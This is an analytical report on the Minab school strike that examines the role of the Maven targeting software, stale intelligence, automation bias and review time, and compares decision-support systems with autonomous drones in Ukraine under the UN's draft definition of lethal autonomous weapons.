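The evidence is much stronger for the claim that Maven passed on the old record. Bloomberg's sources said that the entry was wrong, that staff used Maven to build the list, and that Maven raised no warning about the site. The sources are anonymous, but nothing published since contradicts them on this point. Crootof had already judged in April that bad data in a target-selection system was the likely cause.

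It is harder to say whether this counts as a software error, because that depends on what Maven was supposed to do. Palantir said it was not responsible for the data or for spotting its deficiencies, which could be true even if Maven recommended the school. Its statement that there is no evidence its software was at fault also depends on what the software was supposed to do. If nobody had asked for a program that checks for outdated records, Maven worked as designed when it passed one on.

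An ordinary database would also have passed along the record. The New York Times compared the Minab strike with the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which did not involve AI. The CIA had used outdated maps and mistaken the embassy for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and the strike killed three people. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his staff were spread thin.

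Maven could also have made an old mistake more dangerous by making it look confirmed. A planner who opens a database entry sees one agency's description of a site. When the same entry comes back as a ranked recommendation, the planner may think a second source has confirmed it, although the software has only read the first one. Feldstein told O'Connor that because software now does so much of the work of combining intelligence, design flaws can easily cause "outsized problems". It is unknown whether anyone at CENTCOM read the Minab recommendation as confirmation.

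It is also unclear whether Maven could have caught the error. According to The Decoder, at least two intelligence databases have never been linked to the authoritative target database, and the analyst's 2019 note was in a tool that also lacked a link. If Maven could not read the note, it would have needed recent satellite images or public web pages, and an instruction to compare them with the record.

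### Trust in the software, and the person who decides

Over-reliance on Maven would mean that someone skipped a check, or did it less carefully, because of the system. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly automation bias. The direct evidence is a Bloomberg report in which people involved in the review said that some CENTCOM personnel had put too much confidence in Maven's recommendations, and that some had expected it to flag stale intelligence.

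That is more evidence than anyone has produced for misidentification, but it has gaps. No public account shows that the people who trusted Maven too much were the ones who handled the Minab target. A check could also have been missed for other reasons, such as the commanders' haste at the start of the war. One check, target vetting, is officially optional. The Decoder reports that American targeting doctrine includes it to test the accuracy of the underlying intelligence, and that nobody has established whether CENTCOM used it before the Iran strikes. A former senior intelligence official found it unthinkable that a commander would skip it on the first day of a campaign.

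*AI, international law, and the Minab test* (Perez, 2026) relays the argument that the US military probably hit the school by "blindly following" an AI recommendation. Perez, a legal scholar in Paris, presents this over-reliance as likely but not established, and he was writing before Bloomberg's sources spoke. Their account makes the argument more plausible but doesn't prove it for this target.

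Officials said in March that the cause was probably human error. This did not rule out over-reliance on a machine, which is itself a human error. The two explanations can also both be true of the US Navy's shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988, which killed 290 people. O'Connor cites it as a disaster from before AI that investigators blamed on an overwhelmed crew. Crootof uses it as a leading example of automation bias, because the combat system on the USS Vincennes marked the airliner with the icon of a fighter jet and the crew believed the icon although other data contradicted it.

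Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Bloomberg in June that the strike was "a really terrible thing to happen", but that this use of Claude had not broken the company's policies. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026), he said "We don't know exactly how these models were used", but he thought the company's principle that a human makes the final decision "was obeyed here". The Next Web objected that he could not know this without knowing how the military used the model. Amodei may have been inferring it from the Pentagon's rules, under which a commander approves every target. That would be a reasonable inference, but it is weak evidence of what happened in this case.

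David Petraeus, a retired general who once led CENTCOM, made a similar remark on 23 October at a conference in India. EconoTimes reports him as saying that AI had helped with the targeting but a person made the decision, and describes this as his own assessment. His account is consistent with everything else known about the strike. No serious account describes Maven launching a missile, and Bloomberg did not report that it ordered the attack.

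But any of the four claims could be true even if a person made the final decision. Maven is a decision-support system, so a person approves the target whether the software is right, wrong or repeating an old file. Over-reliance on the software can only happen if a person makes that decision. Neither Amodei nor Petraeus addressed what the person who approved the school as a target had read, or how much of it came from Maven.

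### A thousand targets in a day

People who make the claim about speed usually cite the rate of strikes. US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one about every 86 seconds. That rate doesn't measure how long anyone spent reviewing a target, including the school. Many people can review targets at the same time, and they can start weeks before the first missile.

The average review time depends on the number of reviewers, the hours they work and the number of targets. In a hypothetical case, 40 reviewers working ten hours a day for two weeks would have 5,600 hours, or more than five and a half hours for each of 1,000 targets. With only two days, they would have 48 minutes per target. The strikes would come every 86 seconds in both cases.

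Civilian-harm specialists would have had much less time per target, because CENTCOM had only one left. Working ten hours a day, that person would have had about eight minutes per target over two weeks, or 72 seconds over two days.

The rate can also lead people to overestimate how long reviewers had. By 6 April the total had reportedly reached 13,000 targets, an average of about one every four minutes. That was slower than on the first day, but reviewers may well have had less time for each target, because more of the later ones would have been found during the fighting.

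It would be useful to know how many minutes reviewers spent on each target, from opening the file to approving it, when someone last checked the site against new images, and how many proposed targets reviewers rejected. If reviewers almost never reject a target, the review is probably a formality, however long it takes.

An Israeli military source told The Guardian that in Gaza he would spend "20 seconds for each target" and do dozens of them a day, and that he added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". Both Futurism, which quoted him in its first story about Minab, and Perez use the figure to show how human control can become nominal. The figure describes one officer in another army using a different system, so it can't substitute for one from CENTCOM. His account also sounds more like trust in the machine than the shortage of time people infer from it. At 20 seconds each, even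 100 targets would take only 33 minutes, though he may have had plenty of other work.

Nobody has published review times for Minab. The closest evidence is Bloomberg's finding that the time spent on target lists fell from hours to minutes, but that figure covers whole lists and combines building them with vetting them. Feldstein told O'Connor that operators' time to review targets is "exceedingly small", but he was speaking about these systems in general.

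The missiles reached the school an hour or more after the war began, and a Tomahawk needs a planned route, so the target was almost certainly on the list before the first strike. The pace of the first day therefore cannot have shortened its review. The late order for a large assault could have, but that would explain only a failure in the final check, since the target's entry had been wrong for years.

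The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than the usual one, namely that staff probably had too little time for a proper final check, but that reviewing this site was always possible. It is also doubtful whether the software caused the rush. Leaders ordered the assault and set its date, although they might not have planned such a large first day without a tool that could assemble the target list. Shanahan, the former head of Project Maven, described the danger at a Stanford workshop in June: "You may have a thousand targets, but are they the right targets?"

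### Semafor's case against the humans

On 18 March, the news site Semafor published the most direct challenge to the AI story, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). The article relied on former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, who blamed the thousands of people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs to build target lists long before a war.

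He argued that the Guard compound was a deliberate target, the military's term for a fixed site that planners select in advance. It had probably been on a list that the United States built up over decades and military lawyers had reviewed. He wrote that AI mostly helps the military with unknown or moving targets, so there was little reason to use it here. If anyone had recognised the school, the site would have come off the list.

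Analysts missed subtle changes in the satellite images, such as the new walls and the separate entrance, and either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Human reviewers would normally check the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seemed odd, they could ask for computer-vision software to compare old and new images pixel by pixel. Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone had asked for this. Without such a comparison, a reviewer with outdated information had little reason to doubt the record.

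His boldest conclusion from this was that AI would have been unlikely to make this error. Software can take in far more information than a team of analysts. A closer look at the images or a simple internet search could have prevented the strike, and Reuters had found the school in Iranian business listings.

The September disclosures support much of this. People created the wrong record and left it uncorrected for years. But at least some analysts noticed the changes, according to Chennamkulath, and the main database stayed as it was. Albergotti had allowed for that possibility in a parenthesis, which turned out to be the more important half of his explanation because the failure was more in record-keeping than in observation.

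The disclosures are harder to reconcile with "not AI" in Albergotti's headline. Bloomberg's sources said that Maven was involved in the target list for the first day, including fixed sites, and that some staff trusted it too much. Albergotti wrote that the early speculation about AI had "turned out to be wrong", which holds for the claim of misidentification but not for the other claims. He also described how the last human check normally works, but according to later reports, commanders in this campaign set aside warnings that their data needed re-vetting. He did, however, write that the more immediate worry was whether reviewers could keep up with AI or would approve targets without time to vet them.

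He claims that AI might have prevented the strike. The AI already in the military's targeting process in February did not catch the school, but a system that automatically compared each old entry with recent images and public maps might well have done so, because the painted walls and the school's website were easy to find. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts want such a system, including automatic checks against services such as Google Maps. CENTCOM seems to agree, since The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reported in September that it had tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Someone would still have had to act on the system's warning, though, and officers had overridden other warnings about the age of their data.

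Whether AI makes targeting safer in general is a separate question. Albergotti compares AI targeting with self-driving cars, which have far fewer fatal accidents than human drivers but attract more outrage when they kill someone. The available evidence on Maven does not support the comparison. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for Airwars of early military AI in Somalia, found that civilian harm rose after the United States introduced AI into its targeting there, and found no evidence that the technology had reduced it. This does not prove that AI caused the rise, and Maven has changed a great deal since then, but the analysis is one of the few attempts to examine results.

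The volume of strikes complicates the comparison further, as Albergotti acknowledged. If human planners get one target in 100 wrong and hit 100 targets, they make one mistake. If software halves the error rate but lets them hit 1,000 targets, they make five.

Researchers have a baseline for human error. Crootof cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents that found misidentification caused half of the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such errors often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI that merely copies existing military tasks can speed up these errors. To find out whether it does, the Pentagon would have to count wrong targets among those chosen with and without Maven. No such count for the Iran war is public.

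## Autonomous weapons and decision aids: Minab and Ukraine's drones compared

Maven suggests targets, and people decide whether to attack them. The weapons on the agenda in Geneva two days after the strike are meant to work without a person making that decision. Whether Minab belongs in the same discussion depends on how governments define an autonomous weapon, and they were still settling the wording on the last day of their September talks.

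### The definition in the rolling text

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the December draft that delegates had before them in March, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components". It must be able to "identify, select, and engage a target", and do so "without intervention by a human operator in the execution of these tasks". A single drone can meet this description, and so can a sensor, a computer and a launcher that are miles apart if they work as one system.

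The text does not define the three verbs. In ordinary military usage, to identify an object is to recognise what it is, for example a tank rather than a tractor. To select is to choose a particular tank to attack, and to engage is to use force against it. A camera that labels every vehicle on a road only identifies them. If its software also picks one vehicle and fires a gun at it without anyone approving the shot, the camera, software and gun together meet all three conditions.

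The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, had put "identify" back into the text over the winter. Some participants worried that the word would narrow the definition, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, a bulletin from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. Each verb in the definition adds a condition, so a government could argue that its drone does not identify anything if an engineer has already taught it what a tank looks like. In den Bosch therefore added that a system still counts if a human operator "sets the parameters of the target(s)". Someone who sends a drone to attack tanks in a certain valley has set parameters, but the drone still chooses which tank to attack.

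The definition became paragraph 25 of the group's final report. UNODA (2026) lists a separate paper, dated 31 August, with the chair's suggestions for that paragraph. Three days later he asked delegates not to discuss it yet because it might still change, according to an automatic transcript of the meeting (UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026)). On 4 September, hours before the group adopted the report, he put on record how the group understood the paragraph.

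According to a second automatic UN transcript, he said that the words "is capable of" govern the whole definition. The group had considered wording based on a system's purpose or primary function but had not adopted it. On this reading, a drone that can hunt by itself is an autonomous weapon system even while a pilot is flying it. The definition would also cover the guns on many warships that can detect and shoot down incoming missiles automatically, whether or not the crew has switched the automatic mode on. The December text left room to exclude "certain types of systems" later.

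In den Bosch also distinguished a class of targets from a "specific group of targets". If people give a weapon a class of targets and it selects which objects in that class to attack, it is still an autonomous weapon system. A specific group is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation they have identified. A weapon that only carries out their choice would presumably fall outside the definition.

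### Why Minab falls outside it

A decision-support system can identify objects and recommend them for attack, but it does not carry out the attack. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist, and Jessica Dorsey, a legal scholar, wrote in Asia Times that AI already shapes how people perceive targets and risks. In their view, an autonomous weapon moves from influencing human judgement to "exercising the targeting function itself". If everyone involved went home once the software had started work, a decision-support system would produce a list that nobody acted on, while an autonomous weapon that someone had already activated would still carry out its attack.

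At Minab, officers put the building on the strike list, perhaps on Maven's recommendation, and under US procedure a commander had to approve it. The Tomahawk then flew to the coordinates they had given it and did not search for a target. People therefore intervened in both the selection and the attack, so on the public record the strike did not involve an autonomous weapon system.

The phrase "technological components" could include targeting software. If Maven had passed the coordinates straight to a ship's launcher, and the missile had launched without anyone's approval, Maven and the missile together would meet the definition. No account of the strike describes such a link, and nothing published suggests that Maven can launch a weapon, so the chair's September explanation leads to the same answer. How carefully the person who approved the school as a target read the file affects the quality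 of human control, but the definition depends only on whether a person intervened.

Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, came to a similar view within weeks of the strike. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, a Military Times article of 24 March, Livingstone (2026) asked people who build semi-autonomous weapons what they thought had gone wrong. Matviyuk had no inside knowledge of Minab, but he thought it was "almost definitely a strike on the [given] coordinates", and that the main problem was "how close the military object was to the school", not the AI.

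He was probably right about the coordinates, but his point about distance is weaker. Distance matters when a missile strays or a blast spreads, but the school took at least one direct hit in a series of precise hits on individual buildings. If the school had been a kilometre from the base and the database had still listed it as a military site, the missile would still have hit it. The school's location matters mainly because it explains the old record.

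Software helps Matviyuk's drones find the target, but he said the final strike is "always carried out by the operator's command" to protect civilians. Every other Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Livingstone said the same. An operator who sees the target through the drone's camera might notice children in a yard. The people who chose the target in Minab were working from a file, and nobody gets a similar last look when a Tomahawk flies a preset route. Going by how Matviyuk and his competitors describe their drones, neither system is autonomous, but the drone, which has more AI on board, keeps a person closer to the moment of attack.

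### From the pilot to the machine

Both armies in Ukraine use drones with widely varying levels of automation, often on the same stretch of front. The table shows each type's status in March 2026.

| Type of drone | What a person chooses | What the software does | Status in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted | The route, the target and the moment of attack | Keeps the drone stable | In mass use |
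| Sent to coordinates | The point to hit | Follows the route | In use |
| Terminal guidance | The target, on live video | Steers the last stretch | In wide use |
| Onboard recognition with approval | Whether to attack what the software has found | Finds and marks possible targets | In use, with many misses |
| Swarm | The targets or the area, and usually permission to strike | Divides the work among the drones | Mostly in testing |
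| Fully autonomous | The area, the time and perhaps the type of target | Picks the target and attacks | Not in acknowledged use |

A pilot controls an ordinary attack drone by radio or through a fibre-optic cable that unspools behind it. Kramer (2026) reports in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, a syndicated New York Times report, that the pilots have become prime targets. The radio link also fails when the enemy jams it or when the drone drops behind a hill or a building. A drone with preset coordinates needs no pilot, but it can only hit a fixed point. Like a Tomahawk, it can use those coordinates to hit a building, but it would miss a truck that had driven away.

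Terminal guidance lets a drone reach its target after losing the link to its pilot. The pilot flies the drone towards the target and marks it on the video. Software then tracks that patch of the image from frame to frame and steers to keep it in the centre. If the signal drops in the last few hundred metres, the drone continues to the target and engages it without further help. The pilot still selected the target, so terminal guidance alone does not make a drone an autonomous weapon. Soldiers and engineers call this stage the "last mile". Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer killed* (2026), a summary of the same New York Times reporting, notes that until the summer of 2026 the two armies had used machine vision on a large scale only for this stage.

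Onboard recognition comes before that choice. Developers train a model on thousands of images to recognize categories such as a river, a military truck or a person, and the model then marks possible targets in the drone's video. Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026), another summary of New York Times reporting, shows that by January both sides were fielding drones that could fly, hunt and strike with little human control. Some completed the final seconds of an attack on their own. The word "little" matters because a drone that finds a truck and waits for approval differs from one that attacks without waiting, even if the two look the same from the ground.

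The Hornet is a good example of a semi-autonomous drone. Perennial Autonomy, a company founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, makes it, and Ukraine's Azov Corps used it against Russian supply vehicles in the spring. The Kyiv Independent reports that it costs 5,000 dollars, has a range of up to 200 kilometres and has semi-autonomous targeting. It can apparently fly itself over Russian-held territory using AI, according to *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026), a France 24 article reposted by Modern Ghana. However, part of the campaign's early success came from a Starlink satellite link that the Azov Corps added to the drones, which suggests that a better connection helped even though the drone could do much of the work alone.

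Recognition was also unreliable. Matviyuk told Livingstone that automatic targeting caught less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. He thought it suited large offensives against targets in the open. Livingstone also cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. The software has probably improved since then, but these figures help explain why drone makers kept an operator.

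A false identification can kill someone, whereas a missed target means a lost opportunity for the attacker, and the software may give no sign of doubt. In 2021 an experimental US Air Force system was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions while reporting 90 per cent confidence. Major General Daniel Simpson attributed the errors to the wrong training data. If an autonomous drone used a similar model and attacked whenever its confidence exceeded 80 per cent, it would attack almost every time, and about three attacks in four would be mistakes. An operator looking at the same picture might stop some of them.

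### How a swarm divides the work

In a swarm, several drones coordinate through software, so one person can direct the group instead of each drone needing its own pilot. Suppose an operator sends six drones against four parked trucks. The drones share their positions, battery levels and payloads. The software assigns the nearest suitable drone to each truck, spaces out the arrivals to prevent collisions, and keeps two drones in reserve. If one of the four fails or the enemy shoots it down, a reserve drone takes its place without a new order from the operator.

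In this example, the operator may have decided a great deal or very little. If she marked the four trucks on her screen, the software only assigns the drones to the trucks. The trucks are then a specific group of targets in the sense that in den Bosch described. If she marked a stretch of road and gave the order "trucks", the software on the drones also classifies vehicles as trucks and selects which to attack, and the swarm is an autonomous weapon system. In an intermediate version, the software can find the trucks and show her the list for approval before the drones strike. All three versions could use the same aircraft and much the same code.

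Ukraine's drone swarms were still at an early stage in March. In May, after developers presented their systems at a conference in Lviv, the OECD's *Ukraine Develops AI-Controlled Swarm Drones for Military Use* described them as being in testing and early deployment, with no reported incidents. The entry is a machine-written summary in a database of AI risks, so it is weak evidence of how often units used swarms. It also refers to "autonomous coordinated attacks" without distinguishing drones that coordinate by themselves from drones that choose their own targets.

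### Ten drones near Bakhmut

In June 2026, New Scientist reported that fully autonomous drones had killed people two years earlier, citing the Ukrainian drone manufacturer Alexander Kokhanovskyy. As Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) retells it, ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and killed two Russian soldiers. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), an analysis by the researcher Gerald Mako, places this test near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. The drones cut their communications link, searched with onboard AI and attacked without human input.

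If this happened, it easily meets the definition, because people chose only the area and the moment of launch and the drones did the rest. An order to kill "everything" hardly even specifies a class of targets, and it makes no distinction between a soldier who is fighting, one who is wounded or trying to surrender, and a resident who stayed behind. Kokhanovskyy seems to have regarded this as a selling point. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead", he said at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*.

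The evidence for the killings is his own word. *Line Crossed?* describes him as having "confirmed" them, but he made the claim himself, and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it. He also has an interest in the matter, because he wants Ukraine to drop its rule against fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack and is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that need a person only for the last step.

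Mako points out that such attacks are hard to check because a drone without a data link may leave no operator logs or video. Proof of the two deaths would have to come from another source, such as a second drone observing the attack, nearby soldiers or Russian records. The test is plausible, since most of the parts already existed in 2024 and a small trial in a heavily contested area would not have been difficult to arrange. However, the account of it is uncorroborated and comes from someone who sells the technology.

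Even if the account is accurate, it describes a single trial and does not show that Ukraine was routinely using autonomous weapons when the diplomats met in March. By July, however, the Ukrainian armed forces were testing AI systems in Crimea that select targets independently, according to Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently lost his post as defence minister. Nobody had reported any deaths from those tests.

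### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The evidence for the July case is much better. On 6 July, Russian Molniya drones, cheap aircraft that look like large model planes, attacked a petrol station in the south-eastern Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. One of them killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old university student, and two men aged 41 and 48. Ukrainian officials and drone experts say nobody was flying it. People had programmed it to head for the station, and once close, it chose an exact target by itself, most likely the propane tanks. Kramer reports that it hit a wall on the way and exploded.

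Investigators found that the drones had cameras but no antennas. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Wreckage from the attacks on the city contained Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars. The module in the fatal drone was not encrypted, so the experts could see the terrain images it used to stay on course. They said they could also tell from its code what it had been trained to recognise and attack, including propane tanks.

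The missing antennas and the radio silence are good evidence that no pilot was steering at the end, although they would also fit a drone flying to fixed coordinates. The terrain images show that the drone could navigate by sight, but only the code shows that it could choose a target. Only the Ukrainian side is known to have examined the code.

The New York Times photographed Nvidia modules in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. But Meduza noticed that the article does not show the remains of the fatal drone. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called the module "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI, which is a more cautious claim than saying it proves what happened on 6 July.

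Together, the findings make it likely that the drone was looking for a target of its own when it crashed. Whether that makes it an autonomous weapon system under the September definition depends on the target. If the target was the petrol station, people selected it, and the drone only chose where on the site to strike. If it was the tank, people supplied a place and a class of object, and the drone was going to select the target itself.

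The second reading is better because the definition depends on what a system can do. A drone that recognises propane tanks and attacks them without a link to anyone could do the same at a different site. It would help to know whether the drone was programmed to search elsewhere or crash where it was if it found no tanks at the petrol station. A drone that could attack only within the site would be closer to terminal guidance than one that could roam.

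The six Molniyas flew together, but they may not have been a swarm. Without radio they could hardly have exchanged messages in flight, so each may have been following its own program.

Although the technology differed, people made the decision that put civilians in danger in both Minab and Zaporizhzhia. They picked the place beforehand, and the weapon arrived without anyone steering it. In Minab they also picked the exact building, based on a false description. In Zaporizhzhia, the choice of a petrol station was apparently deliberate. Local air defence officials say that Russia has been testing these drones on civilian objects such as pumps and propane tanks, as well as on military recruitment centres.

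### Why the Red Cross still saw no confirmed use

The New York Times published its report on Zaporizhzhia on 24 August. The same day, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that experts believed the three deaths were the first Russia had inflicted "without a human in the loop", meaning with no person in the chain leading to the attack. The next day, Laurent Gisel of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) told reporters in Geneva that there was no confirmed evidence that anyone had used fully autonomous weapons, according to the UN (2026) summary of the briefing.

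The ICRC and the UN presented a joint appeal for rules on these weapons that day. UN's *Autonomous weapons controls* mentions "unconfirmed reports" that fully autonomous drones were now on the battlefield. Associated Press' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026) says that neither organisation had confirmed any use. Other outlets were less careful. OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), again a machine-written entry, calls Zaporizhzhia one of the first confirmed cases and states that the drone "independently selected and struck a gas station". In Kramer's account, people selected the petrol station and the drone hit a wall.

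Some of the disagreement is about proof. The Bakhmut account depends on one manufacturer. The Zaporizhzhia findings come from Ukrainian officials, whose country is at war with Russia, though Nvidia's confirmation supports part of them. A newspaper can publish such findings with attribution, but the ICRC works on both sides of the front line and has to be able to defend in Moscow what it says about Russian weapons. It would have been surprising if the ICRC had called the case confirmed one day after the story appeared.

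The word "fully" is also part of the reason. Anyone who thinks a fully autonomous weapon must choose its target without human guidance can leave out Zaporizhzhia, where people chose the petrol station. On 25 August, governments had not agreed on a definition that could settle the point. Their September wording makes the case harder to leave out, because a weapon can stay in the category even if a person sets its parameters.

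People also mean different things by "use". A weapon may be able to select and attack targets on its own while an operator still approves each attack. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) states that countries are already "developing and using weapons capable of selecting targets" and attacking them without human intervention. That can be compatible with Gisel's statement if the armies that own such weapons have kept a person in charge of each attack, or if nobody has been able to prove otherwise. Burkhalter (2026), in *Will killer robots be banned after a conference in Geneva?*, makes a similar point about Ukraine's drones and American targeting in the Middle East, where the reported use of AI "does not rule out human control".

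On this evidence, Russia probably used an autonomous weapon in Zaporizhzhia, as a test, and Ukraine may have used one in 2024. When the March session met, the reported Ukrainian test was not yet public and the Zaporizhzhia strike had not happened. Delegates who cited Ukraine that week could point to terminal guidance and semi-autonomous hunting, and to how both were developing.

### Is the line growing thin?

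*Line Crossed?* concludes from the Bakhmut report that "the difference between 'AI-assisted' and 'AI-decided' is collapsing". There is a good technical case for this. A semi-autonomous drone can already find a truck, show it to the operator and steer itself into it after approval. An engineer can make the drone autonomous by removing the approval step. Kokhanovskyy's drones reportedly had a mode for this, so the same aircraft could be semi-autonomous or autonomous depending on a setting. Mako observes that military institutions write rules for hardware they keep for years, while a software update can change what that hardware does within a week.

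Armies have strong reasons to stop requiring an operator to approve each strike. Jamming cuts the link to the drone when the operator needs it most, pilots are in danger, and one person can approve only a limited number of attacks. Matviyuk insists on an operator's command for every strike, but he also told Livingstone that his company supports "using the human element less and less". Mako expects commanders to see removing people from the decision as a practical necessity before any formal rule allows it.

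Human approval of decision aids' recommendations may be becoming a formality. According to the Arms Control Association, many analysts worry that people have less and less time to review these recommendations, which raises the risk of error. If an officer approves whatever the software recommends, the result may be much the same as if the software had fired on its own.

Autonomous weapons and decision aids are still different categories, although it is easy to cross from one to the other. For most attacks, one can ask whether a person picked out the specific object before the weapon struck it. Someone did in Minab, but by Kokhanovskyy's account nobody did near Bakhmut. Zaporizhzhia is hard to classify because people chose the site and the drone chose the target within it, but the other two cases are clear. The capability test also answers part of the technical argument. Under that test, a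 drone that needs only a change of setting to find and attack targets on its own already counts as an autonomous weapon system, even if a government promises to leave the setting off.

The practical reasons for keeping the categories apart are clearest in the December text, whose measures suit a weapon that acts on its own after launch. Under it, states should limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, and make sure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time or that it can destroy or disable itself. These limits would have mattered near Bakhmut, but a duration limit or a self-destruct mechanism has little relevance to a program that produces a list.

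Other safeguards were needed at Minab, such as dating intelligence and blocking attacks when it is too old, linking analysts' notes to the target database, and having enough staff to question target descriptions. The December text includes none of them. A ban on autonomous weapons would not have prevented the Tomahawk strike on the school on 28 February, even if every army had obeyed it.

If campaigners stretch the term "autonomous weapon" to cover Maven, the governments that rely on such software have another reason to resist a treaty, and the treaty's specific limits become harder to write. The officers and officials who left the Minab record uncorrected for years could also blame a machine. If governments instead treat any human involvement as enough to make a weapon a mere decision aid, Russia could say that a person chose the petrol station and that its drone only assisted. For a similar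 reason, Mako's article distinguishes the AI-assisted targeting of the Iran war, in which a person holds final authority, from a test that "shifts that final decision to the machine itself". He argues that the distinction matters legally.

Some rules can still apply to both autonomous weapons and decision aids. The December text calls for states to test systems in realistic conditions, train operators in the systems' limits and reduce automation bias. All three measures would also be sensible for Maven, and a government could adopt them for its targeting software without calling it a weapon.

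Some experts would even require AI on board weapons. Kramer reports their argument that a weapon able to identify a target and determine whether to strike it is safer than a shell or an unguided bomb, which falls on whatever is there. A missile that compared its target with a description of a naval building, and turned away from a yard with football markings, might have spared the school. That ability alone would not have made it an autonomous weapon system, because people would still have selected the target and the missile could only have aborted the strike. The investigators say they found the same kind of recognition software in Zaporizhzhia, but configured to search for other targets.

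## Human control, and whether it would have saved the school

A commander apparently approved the attack on the Minab school, but that did not protect the people inside. Most governments in the Geneva talks want "human control" over the use of force, by which they mean more than signing an order. Their draft rules would not have applied to Maven, but Minab is still a fair test of the idea, because anyone who approves an attack based on a machine's output needs much the same things whether the machine is a drone or a program that ranks targets.

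### What control requires besides approval

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told delegates in a video message on 2 March that "human judgment and control must be retained in every use of force," according to an automatic UN transcript. Governments have no agreed way of telling whether such control exists. Their proposals, and those of the Red Cross and campaigners, mostly describe what a person needs to have control: knowledge of the target and its surroundings, time to judge, an understanding of the system, and the authority to refuse.

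The Red Cross puts the most weight on what people know when they use a weapon. At the September session, its delegate said that the law of war requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. They must be able to "anticipate, direct and limit" those effects, according to an automatic UN transcript. A gunner cannot steer a shell after firing it, but she can still control its effects in this sense if she knows what is at the coordinates and how far the fragments will fly.

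Several delegations worried about how much time and thought would go into the judgement. Bangladesh said that human involvement must not become "merely remote or procedural". Norway said the law may require a new judgement when circumstances change, so it objected to a draft that could be read as saying one decision before activation is always enough.

The campaigners' main concern has been that users understand the system. An earlier version of the rolling text asked states to make a weapon's effects "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible for using it. The chair removed this line, and Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) asked him to restore it. In *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the March session, Stop Killer Robots suggested another place in the text for the same four terms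 and doubted that simulations could reliably test complex systems. In another statement that day, Stop Killer Robots (2026) called users' "functional understanding" a key component of control. Users do not have to be able to read the code, but they should know what the system can detect, what it will miss and where its information comes from.

Authority means that a person's judgement changes what happens. Norway wanted people to be able to apply their decisions to the weapon. Belgium feared that one draft paragraph would let someone at the manufacturer approve a major mission change proposed by the weapon itself, so it wanted a human operating the system to make that decision. By the same standard, a reviewer has control over a target if they can put it on hold, but not if they can only attach a comment to it.

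### "Good faith human judgement and care"

On the Wednesday evening of the March session, the chair handed out revised paragraphs on human control, which delegates debated on Thursday afternoon and Friday morning. According to Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, the US delegation refused to accept the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Many delegations objected that this was not enough to protect civilians or uphold the law. Varella, who works for a disarmament group that wants a treaty, sees the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic as part of the background, but the US position is much older than that quarrel.

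In a written submission to the UN, the United States quoted its own 2017 working paper, which argued against defining autonomous weapons by how sophisticated the machine is. According to the paper, what matters for the law is "how human beings are using the weapon and what they expect it to do". The same reasoning counts against the word "control", which draws attention to the link between operator and machine and away from the commander's decision.

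*Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an article by two outside researchers on the website of West Point's Lieber Institute, describes three arguments that US delegates make repeatedly. The first is that existing law already demands human judgement where it matters, in distinguishing soldiers from civilians, weighing expected civilian harm and taking precautions. The second is that a fixed standard of control would restrict American forces against enemies who ignore it. The third is that commanders and operators stay accountable in any case. Pentagon policy asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and what is appropriate varies. A system that shoots down drones over a ship may need less human input in the moment than an armed drone looking for targets in a city.

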